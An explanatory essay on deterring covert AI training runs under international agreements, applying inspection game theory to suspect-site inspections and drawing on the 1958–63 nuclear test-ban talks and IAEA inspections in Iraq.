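# Deterring Covert AI Training Runs with Suspect-Site Inspections

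## Covert training runs and the arithmetic of deterrence

A covert training run is one that a party to an international agreement carries out above the agreed limit for training AI models and hides from the other parties. No agreement that limits training runs appears to be in force, so there is no record of inspectors catching or missing a covert run. Draft agreements do exist, and so does a body of mathematics about inspectors and cheats, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces to the arms-control problems of the 1960s. The simplest result in that mathematics is a rule for when the chance of detection outweighs the gain from cheating.

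### What a training run is and how to measure one

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve by some measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text. A training run is one such process from start to finish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. It defines a training run broadly, to include both the first pass over huge datasets and any later rounds of tuning. Under a narrower definition, a developer could keep improving a finished model without ever starting a "run".

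A run's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that all this adjusting takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

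The time a training run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the speed of the hardware, which is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, they would need about two years for 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over a day. These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed, but real runs are slower, perhaps by half. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

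Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. They use compute as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can, in principle, check it. Compute also ties a large run to thousands of specialised chips, a building and a power supply. However, a fixed compute limit becomes less strict over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year.

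Proposals differ on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which only four specify compute thresholds, and those four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range makes a large difference to an inspector, because a cluster that passes the lower limit in a day or two would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the higher one.

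### Declared sites and suspect sites

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, which are facilities that it reports to a common technical body and opens to inspection. In a routine inspection of a declared site, inspectors have an address and a list of what should be there, and they look for a mismatch. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, worked this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes "Type One" inspections, in which each side verified the other's declared data at missile, submarine and air bases.

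A suspect-site inspection begins with evidence of a possible violation, usually at an undeclared site. The inspectors may not know what they will find, and the host may not want them there. START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, treated these inspections as a separate category. The US State Department's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists them beside baseline-data inspections, new-facility inspections and several other types. Under START, a suspect site could also be a place that both sides had already named. A US Department of Defense index of START documents includes an entry for removing one facility, Bershet', from an agreed list of places open to suspect-site inspection.

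A covert training run could take place in either setting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore give the verifier two jobs: checking that AI chips are used as declared and within the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre, a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly treats covert projects as a separate target from declared organisations and declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as limits are lowered. They point out that if it fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the compute that its owners choose to show.

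In arms control, suspicion has mostly come from national technical means, which include satellites, intercepted signals and other monitoring that a state carries out without the other side's cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia have learned most of what they know about each other's compliance this way, and have used data exchanges and on-site inspections to supplement and confirm it.

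### When cheating does not pay

Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport is a small version of the problem. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, asks how often inspectors must check tickets to make fare-dodging pointless. A dodger saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60 (invented figures), a dodger checked on one ride in twenty would pay the same on average as an honest passenger. If checks were more frequent, buying a ticket would cost less on average than dodging.

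Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. Set the value of complying at zero. Let G, the value of evasion, be what the state gains if nobody ever catches it, and let L, the penalty, be what it loses if somebody does. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that others notice the violation, inspect in time and prove it. A violator then loses L with probability p and gains G with probability 1 − p. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

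pL ≥ (1 − p)G

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) ≥ G, and dividing by G + L gives the deterrence threshold:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

Avenhaus writes the same condition in terms of the chance of escaping detection. At the exact threshold, the state is indifferent between complying and violating.

The threshold for detection probability depends only on the ratio of the gain, G, to the penalty, L. If G equals L, the threshold is 0.5, so inspectors must catch at least half of violations. If G is nine times L, it is 0.9. A state that believes a secret model would give it a lasting military lead might put G far higher still, and the threshold then approaches certainty, which no inspection system provides. Deterrence then depends on raising the penalty. At a detection probability of p, L must be at least G(1 − p)/p, which is a ninth of the gain when p is 0.9 and nine times the gain when p is 0.1.

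Calculating this threshold takes more than satellite resolution and inspection schedules. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), *Inspection Games over Time*, the economist Akira Okada writes that the best way to find a violation quickly can depend on technical quantities alone, whereas deterrence also depends on political ones, namely how much each side values each outcome. A few officials hold those values, and outsiders have to guess them.

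Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials and political scientists have long objected to this kind of analysis because it assumes that a state might cheat on a treaty it has freely ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Four steps to getting caught

The single number p hides a chain of events, and a violator escapes if any link fails.

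Before a suspect site can be inspected, somebody has to notice it. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, bank records and insiders willing to talk, among other methods. They acknowledge that none is foolproof and rely on each to cover gaps in the others. Two independent methods that each had a 50% chance of detecting a site would together have a 75% chance. Combining real methods helps less than that, because a small site gives off less heat, draws less power and employs fewer people who might talk, which makes it harder to detect by several methods at once.

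A government then has to request an inspection. It may hesitate to reveal how it got its information, or to start a dispute over ambiguous pictures. The rules may also require others to agree. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay with the nuclear-policy specialist James McKeon, warns AI researchers that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although the technology also had limits.

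Inspectors need timely access to suspected sites. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the aim of nuclear inspections as deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. That deadline is hard to meet for training runs. Scher and colleagues would require the host to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, which is fast by diplomatic standards, but a large cluster could pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about that time. The violator could then copy the resulting model file and move it elsewhere before inspectors arrive.

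The inspectors must also prove the violation. Finding a hall full of AI chips does not by itself show what the chips were used for. An agreement can make this step easier by banning undeclared clusters as well as covert runs, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. If a host refuses entry, Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

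Multiplying the four chances gives p, provided that each one is the chance of that step once the earlier steps have succeeded. Take some purely illustrative numbers. The site comes to notice with probability 0.7, a request follows with probability 0.8, access comes in time with probability 0.9, and the inspectors prove their case with probability 0.8. Then

p = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

Each step is fairly likely to succeed, yet the violator still escapes detection six times in ten. At that detection probability, a violator expects to lose by cheating only if the gain G is below about 0.68 times the penalty L, so the penalty must be at least roughly one and a half times the gain. Perfect surveillance would raise the first step's probability to 1, but would raise the overall detection probability p only to about 0.58. If G is nine times L and all four steps are equally reliable, each must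 succeed more than 97 times in 100 to deter cheating.

### What the condition assumes

The historical cases and the hidden-computation cases that follow them each test at least one of these four steps or one of the formula's assumptions.

The formula assumes a violator that weighs costs and knows p, the probability of detection. In practice, deterrence depends on what the violator's leaders believe that probability to be. If an adviser assures them that the chance of discovery is one in ten, a system that actually catches six in ten violations can fail to deter them. A reputation for good intelligence can also deter a state that would have escaped detection. This is one reason game theorists study inspectors who announce their strategy in advance and commit to it. The formula also averages over outcomes, so it doesn't account for a government's willingness to take risks. A government that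 thinks it is about to lose a race may cheat even when the formula implies that it would be deterred.

The calculation also assumes that the penalty is imposed. Much of the writing on AI verification leaves this question open. Koopmanschap and Barten treat detection as the endpoint and don't settle what response would deter, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future research. Yet deterrence depends as much on L, the violator's loss if caught, as on p, the probability of detection. If G, the gain from cheating, equals L but the other parties impose the penalty only half the time, the expected penalty halves and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A violator that keeps the trained model after discovery also keeps the gain, which reduces L to the punishment minus G. If the punishment is then smaller than G, cheating pays even when discovery is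 certain.

Lastly, the formula assumes few false alarms, that is, few indications of a violation where there is none. A state that expects false accusations gets less out of complying, so cheating looks better by comparison. Avenhaus includes this cost. If a complying state faces a false alarm with probability a, and each one costs it F, his condition becomes

p ≥ (G + aF) / (G + L)

If G equals L, a one-in-five chance of a false alarm that is half as harmful to a state as the real penalty raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55. Inspectors cannot eliminate this modest rise just by changing how much evidence they require before acting. Acting on weaker evidence catches more cheats but also leads to more accusations against innocent states, and waiting for stronger evidence reduces both.

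## The nuclear test-ban talks: how many inspections deter a violation

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a nuclear test ban from 1958 to 1963. Seismographs of the time often could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so earthquakes could cause false alarms. Sending a team to the site was the obvious way to check, and the negotiators bargained for years over how many such inspections each country would have to accept. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering at most three a year and the United States was asking for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

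### How the negotiators arrived at three and seven

The talks grew out of an agreement that scientists from both sides reached in Geneva in the summer of 1958. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide that a suspicious event needed an inspection.

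Within months, the US Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests studied data from a series of American underground explosions and reported that small earthquakes were both more common and harder to tell from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. In the meantime, the overestimate shaped policy. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that inspectors would have to visit every seismic event in the Soviet Union at least as strong as a half-kiloton explosion, about 1,715 a year. Otherwise, they would have a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons.

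Nobody would have allowed 1,715 inspections, and Eisenhower had already lowered the aim. In March 1959 Christian Herter, then acting Secretary of State, told colleagues that the president wanted to be sure "only that there is a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that this was a new concept. Two other officials replied that deterrence had been part of American thinking since the negotiations began. In May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made a similar argument in a letter to Eisenhower, writing that the mere possibility of inspections would have a "sobering effect" and that no large number would be necessary.

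Both governments therefore wanted inspections to deter violations, but they disagreed about how many were needed. In June 1959 American officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year, which some of them thought would give a high probability of catching any violation. In May 1960, after a discussion that Burr and Montford call inconclusive, American officials agreed to ask for inspections of 20% of the unidentified events above a set seismic magnitude. That came to about 20 inspections a year, which implied about 100 such events. In July the Soviet Union responded by offering three inspections, with no veto.

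The American figure then fell, to as low as 12 in 1961, to eight to ten in 1962 and to seven in early 1963. Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained the last reduction to senators that March, in testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). He said that scientists had more than halved their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size, and that stations outside the Soviet Union could now detect underground explosions inside it. The new estimate roughly fits the lower figure, since a fifth of 100 events is 20 and a fifth of fewer than 50 is fewer than ten.

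An essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, which applies the dispute to limits on AI training, describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That description fits the Soviet figure and the original American choice of a fifth. It fits the fall from 20 to seven less well, because that followed the seismology at least loosely. Still, seven wasn't a technical minimum, since Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy had authorised his chief arms-control official, William Foster, to settle at five.

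Moscow objected to a larger number of inspections mainly because Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and earthquakes had little to do with it. He wrote later that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society. War on the Rocks describes the same problem for AI. A large computing cluster may run commercial products and military projects side by side, and an inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the host can mobilise its computing power.

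A misunderstanding over numbers made the bargaining harder. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the Kennedy-era record, describes two conversations about the number of inspections between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets understood that the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 to accept the lower number, then learned that the United States was not offering it. In March he told the British ambassador that he would "add not a single one". In April, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western powers suggested pooling about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections.

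Americans disagreed about whether seven inspections was the right number. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, described the insistence on inspections as apparently unwarranted given recent advances in seismology. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the possibility of secret underground tests made a comprehensive ban unworkable.

Rusk told the senators that how inspections worked might matter more than how many there were. The US offer of seven depended on agreement about who would choose the tremors to inspect, how large the teams would be, how wide an area they could search, and how long they would have. In the deterrence condition, the quota sets the number of attempts to detect a violation, and the access rules limit how much each attempt adds to the detection probability. Rusk also wanted a treaty under which any test that escaped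 detection would be too small to change the military balance. That requirement lowers the value of evasion, and therefore the deterrence threshold.

### Dresher's game

Mathematicians took up the quota problem during the talks. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of the field to roughly 1961 to 1968 and describes it as work on test-ban inspection that relied on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Melvin Dresher analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. One of his examples was seismic events under a test ban.

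In Dresher's game, n suspicious events occur one after another, and the inspector can inspect at most m of them. The other state can commit at most one violation, by making one of the events a secret test. At each event, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the state decides whether to violate, without knowing each other's choice. The state knows how many inspections remain. Inspecting a violation always exposes it. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if there is none. The game is zero-sum, so the state's score is the negative of the inspector's.

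The smallest interesting case has two events and one inspection. The inspector's scores depend on what each side does at the first event:

| | State complies at first event | State violates at first event |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector uses the inspection | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The entries for a violation follow directly from the rules. If the state complies at the first event and the inspector has used the inspection, the inspector cannot inspect the second event, so the state violates then and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector has saved the inspection, it is certain to be able to examine the second event, so the state has no reason to violate and the score is 0.

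Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the inspector always saved the inspection for the second event, the state would violate at the first, and if the inspector always used it at once, the state would wait. So the inspector has to randomise. Let x be the probability of inspecting the first event. If the state complies there, the inspector's average score is

−1 × x + 0 × (1 − x) = −x

If the state violates there, the average score is

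1 × x − 1 × (1 − x) = 2x − 1

The inspector does best by making these two average scores equal, because the state would otherwise choose whichever was worse for the inspector. Setting −x = 2x − 1 gives x = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. The same calculation for the state gives a probability of 1/3 for violating at the first event. The average score when both sides play as well as they can, here −1/3, is called the value of the game.

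Larger games yield to the same method, working backwards. After each event, what remains is a smaller game with one event fewer and, if the inspector has just used an inspection, one inspection fewer. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. Dresher's general value is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

With n = 2 and m = 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2, which gives −1/3 again. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general formula that covers any number of intended violations and penalties of any size relative to the gain. It reduces to Dresher's formula when there is one intended violation and the penalty equals the gain.

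Von Stengel's extension also shows that the inspector can plan for the remaining events without knowing whether a skipped event was a violation, which inspectors usually don't find out. This holds if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. The best probability of inspecting the next event then depends only on how many events and inspections are left.

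### Three or seven inspections for twenty events

Suppose that 20 suspicious events occur in a year. With the three inspections the Soviets offered, Dresher's formula gives the inspector an expected payoff of −969/1,351, or about −0.72. With the seven the Americans demanded, the payoff is −50,388/137,980, or about −0.37. The four extra inspections would have roughly halved the inspector's expected loss.

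These values are average scores, not probabilities of catching a violation. If inspectors examine the first event with probability p, their average score against a state that violates at that event is 2p − 1. A value of −0.72 therefore means p is about 0.14, and −0.37 means it is about 0.32. Choosing events at random would give slightly higher probabilities, 3/20 (0.15) and 7/20 (0.35). Dresher's inspector starts with lower ones because he must save some inspections for later events. Once the state sees that none are left, it can violate safely.

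In Dresher's game the gain from an undetected violation equals the penalty for a detected one, so the deterrence threshold is 0.5. Neither of the disputed quotas, three and seven inspections, comes near it. Even ten inspections for 20 events give a probability of only about 0.43 at the first event, and the value of the game stays below zero for every quota smaller than the number of events. These results depend heavily on the scores that Dresher chose.

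### An inspector who announces the odds

Under those scores, catching a secret test is worth more to the inspector than having no test. Real governments mostly prefer that no test takes place, because a detected violation means the treaty has failed and can lead to a crisis that neither side wanted. Von Stengel credits a 1966 paper by the mathematician Michael Maschler with the more realistic assumption that both sides lose when a violation is detected. The inspector still prefers catching a violation to missing one, but likes compliance best.

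This change makes cooperation possible. In a zero-sum game, anything that helps the state hurts the inspector, so the two have nothing to agree on. Under Maschler's assumption, both prefer compliance to a detected violation. He showed that an inspector can exploit this shared interest by announcing a random inspection plan in advance and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership.

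The game with two events and one inspection shows how much the commitment is worth. The inspector still loses 1 from a missed violation, but now loses 0.5 from a detected one instead of gaining 1. The state's own gains and losses haven't changed, so the inspector still has to inspect the first event with probability 1/3, but the state's behaviour changes. If the state violates at the first event with probability q, inspecting that event gives the inspector −(1 − q) − 0.5q on average, and saving the inspection gives −q. These are equal when q = 2/3, so the inspector's expected loss is 2/3, twice the loss in Dresher's version. Across both events, the state commits a violation with probability 7/9.

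Suppose the inspector instead makes a binding public announcement that it will inspect the first event with probability 1/3. The state is then indifferent between violating at the first event and waiting, and it would strictly prefer to wait if the probability were slightly higher, so it complies at the first event. With probability 1/3 the inspection has been used by then, and the state violates at the second event. Otherwise it complies at both. The announcement reduces the chance of a violation from 7/9 to 1/3, although the inspector has no more inspections than before and uses them at the same rate.

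The inspector's announcement must be binding because the inspector will be tempted to break it. If the state is complying, inspecting the first event finds nothing and leaves the second unprotected, so the inspector would rather not inspect the first. A state that expects this will violate. Maschler's remedy, as von Stengel describes it, is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify.

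Avenhaus applies the idea to the standard of evidence. In his game, false alarms cost both sides something, so an inspector who expected perfect compliance would rather not inspect at all. Certain compliance therefore can't last if the false-alarm rate is fixed and the inspector chooses only whether to verify. If the inspector instead always verifies and credibly announces how readily it will raise the alarm, it can make the state comply by choosing the right standard. The handbook survey by Avenhaus and colleagues describes leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems in general.

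Under commitment, a fixed quota is weak over a longer series of events. Von Stengel proves that the state complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. If the state wants only one violation, the fraction in Dresher's formula is the probability that the inspections run out and it violates. With 20 events and a penalty equal to the gain, the probability that the inspections run out with at least one event left is 0.72 under a quota of three and 0.37 under a quota of seven.

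The comparison changes if the penalty is heavier. With a penalty nine times the gain, von Stengel's formula puts the probability of a violation at about 0.19 with three inspections and only 0.001 with seven. The deterrence threshold is then 0.1, so inspectors need to examine about two events in 20 on average. Three inspections leave about one to spare for an unlucky year, while seven leave about five. Moving from Moscow's three inspections to Washington's seven could therefore have turned an unreliable deterrent into an almost perfect one, but only if exposure would have harmed the violator far more than a secret test would have helped.

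The number of events matters just as much. Twenty a year keeps the arithmetic simple, but the American estimate of 1960 implied about 100. At a threshold of 0.1, 100 events would call for about ten inspections on average, and a quota of seven would tend to run out before the year ended. The mistaken earthquake count did so much damage to the talks because it inflated the quota that a given level of deterrence seemed to need.

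Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, using a public random device. A violator could then no longer wait until the inspections were used up. The pooled quota of April 1963 would also have helped, though less, by letting inspectors draw on later years' inspections after an unusually busy year.

American officials hoped to use intelligence, rather than chance, to decide which tremors to inspect, and in 1959 the statistician John Tukey was developing ways to get the most out of each choice. Dresher's game leaves this out, since all its events look alike to the inspector. Good intelligence can raise the detection probability well above what random choice achieves. But it also prevents the inspector from announcing the odds, because explaining why one event looks more suspicious than another would reveal sources. Inspectors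 searching for a covert training run would face the same choice between following secret evidence and using odds that the host can check.

### When a heavier penalty leaves cheating unchanged

In an inspection game where the inspector cannot commit in advance to how often it will inspect, raising the penalty for cheating leads the inspector to inspect less often and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point in 1989 in an argument about crime and policing, and it applies equally to treaties.

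A game with a single event is enough to derive the deterrence threshold. Suppose the inspector loses 0.1 from an inspection, 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a detected one. The inspector settles on the inspection rate that leaves the state indifferent between violating and complying. That rate is the threshold, which is a half if the penalty L equals the gain G and a tenth if L is nine times G.

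The state's rate of cheating, q, must also leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The inspector's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.5q if it inspects and q if it doesn't, and these are equal when q = 0.2. The penalty L doesn't appear in that equation, so a ninefold penalty lets the inspector inspect much less often, but the state still cheats one time in five. The general formulas in von Stengel's paper have the same structure, with the inspector's rate depending only on the state's payoffs and the state's rate only on the inspector's payoffs.

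A harsher penalty makes the state more cautious at first, but the inspector responds to the drop in cheating by inspecting less, and cheating becomes attractive again until it returns to its old level. By this reasoning, lowering the cost of inspections would reduce cheating more than harsher punishment would. If an inspection cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, the rate of cheating would halve.

The result doesn't hold if the inspector has committed to a certain inspection rate and so can't inspect less often. The heavier penalty then has the effect one would expect, as in the example with 20 events. The result also depends on inspections being costly. In Avenhaus's arms-control game without false alarms, verifying costs the inspector nothing extra, so the inspector has no reason to stop and the deterrence condition applies unchanged.

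Tsebelis's result can also fail under a treaty quota. Suppose inspectors may examine at most 15% of events. If the penalty equals the gain, they can't reach the 50% threshold, and the state cheats every time. Raising the penalty to nine times the gain lowers the threshold to 10%, which the quota allows, and cheating drops to one time in five. The result holds only when the inspector can already inspect often enough to reach the threshold, and the parties to the test-ban talks disagreed about whether the inspector could.

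Penalties can also affect the side that imposes them. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection in Munich, the transport authority keeps the fines. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves the dodging. Heavier sanctions on a state may instead increase cheating, because they can hurt the countries that impose them. If they raised the inspector's own cost of a detected violation from 0.5 to 0.75, the cheating rate in the example above would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, because the state would know that the inspector had less to gain from finding a violation.

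For a single government, a cheating rate is more naturally read as the inspector's belief about what the state will do. A state doesn't decide to run a secret weapons test one time in five, in the way that one Munich passenger in 60 may dodge the fare on a given day. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) models this kind of uncertainty. The other party may be a violator, which would cheat whatever the risk, a complier, which would comply anyway, or a "deterrable", and the verifier knows only how likely each type is. The model gives criteria for how sensitive detection should be and for when it is best not to verify at all. A larger quota or a harsher penalty can change the behavior only of a deterrable government, so its value as a deterrent depends on how likely the other government is to be of that type.

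## Iraq and North Korea: nuclear inspections where no site was declared

Test-ban inspectors would have chosen from a list of tremors recorded by seismographs, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked for decades from a list that the inspected state drew up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA verify that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In Iraq, the inspectors missed a weapons programme that the government had not declared. In North Korea, they found signs of undeclared plutonium within about two months of starting work, but the government kept them out of the two sites that might have shown how much there was.

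### Counting material at declared sites

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state could possibly make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

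Inspectors also have to notice a loss before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that making metal bomb components would take seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months from used reactor fuel. Natural or low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. These "conversion times" assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA uses them to set its timeliness requirements, so inspectors need to check metal more often than used fuel.

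When they check a store, inspectors usually measure a random sample. The IAEA plans for detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, which it calls low, medium and high. Suppose a store holds N = 200 sealed cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty d = 10 of them. If inspectors measure n cans, any one can escapes measurement with probability 1 − n/N, and all ten emptied cans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

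n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For a detection probability of 0.9, b is 0.1. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.7943, so n is 200 × 0.2057, or about 41.1, and the inspectors measure 42 cans. They need 14 for a detection probability of 0.5 and five for 0.2. The formula can slightly overestimate the sample needed because it treats the ten cans as independent. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, an exact calculation gives the same number or up to three fewer. For a detection probability of 0.9, it gives 41 cans.

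Under the deterrence condition, even the highest of these levels deters a state only if its gain from cheating is at most nine times the penalty, and the lowest only if the gain is at most a quarter of the penalty. The IAEA expects deterrence to increase with its ability to detect violations, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

These probabilities also assume that a measurement always exposes an emptied can. If it does so only 80% of the time, measuring 42 cans gives a detection probability of about 0.84. Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to inspect because there are no cans to count. Inspectors compare the plant's records with measured amounts, and the two never match exactly. The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% in such tests. At that rate, if the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors have an even chance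 of detecting an 8 kg loss only if the standard deviation of the error is at most 3.4 kg. A plant handling 1,000 kg of plutonium would have to measure it to about a third of 1%.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992) writes that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. He led one of the later inspection teams that found out what the rest of the site was used for.

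The accounting seems to have worked for the material Iraq declared. A British minister told Parliament that the IAEA had reported no significant diversion of material under safeguards, but that Iraq had still circumvented the system (Hansard, 1991). The N in the sampling formula included only declared items, so inspectors could have measured every item in the store without learning anything about an undeclared building next door.

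After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all material, equipment and facilities usable for nuclear weapons, and gave the IAEA unusually wide inspection rights. The first team, in May 1991, found bombed buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records. The inspectors noticed that a second site, Tarmiya, had far too large an electricity supply for the transformer factory Iraq claimed it was. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha.

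The discs were the powerful magnets used in calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. The next team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days. By then the discs were gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. While their colleagues argued at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles leaving by the back, loaded with calutron equipment.

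On 7 July, as pressure for tougher sanctions grew, Iraq admitted to using three enrichment methods. It turned out to have nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, about 40 IAEA significant quantities, though the uranium still needed enriching. It had also secretly made six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. Davis and Kay, in Physics Today, estimate that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, writes that Iraq's programme, like those of South Africa and Libya, reached "a high threshold of implementation".

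The failure follows from how a state would choose between routes to a bomb. It can take material from a declared store or produce its own elsewhere, and all else being equal it will choose the route less likely to be detected. If the probability of detection is 0.9 at declared sites and 0.1 elsewhere, deterrence depends on the 0.1, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change that. Good accounting at declared sites did make the bomb more expensive, since Iraq built a secret industry instead of emptying a fuel store. But even though that industry had 27,000 employees, Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that it went undetected for a decade, with much of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks that published sources and other governments' information would have revealed Iraq's apparent intentions if the agency could have combined them.

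### Detection that comes too late

In 1990 Iraq also planned a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel, which inspectors regularly checked. A 1995 IAEA report calls this a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Iraq planned it despite the high chance of discovery, and although it never diverted the fuel, the report attributes that to bomb damage during the war.

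Part of the reason may be that inspectors came every six months, while the IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state needs at most three months to turn used fuel into bomb components. Iraq's work was behind schedule, so it might well have taken longer. Iraq had also invaded Kuwait that August and already faced sanctions and a possible war, so the additional penalty for breaking a safeguards agreement may have looked small.

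*Timely inspection and deterrence* models this problem as a game. As in Dresher's game, the number of inspections in a given period is fixed and the state violates at most once, but here the violation counts as caught only if an inspection exposes it within the critical time. The model distinguishes a state that can use what it learns during the period, such as when the inspectors last came, from one that can't.

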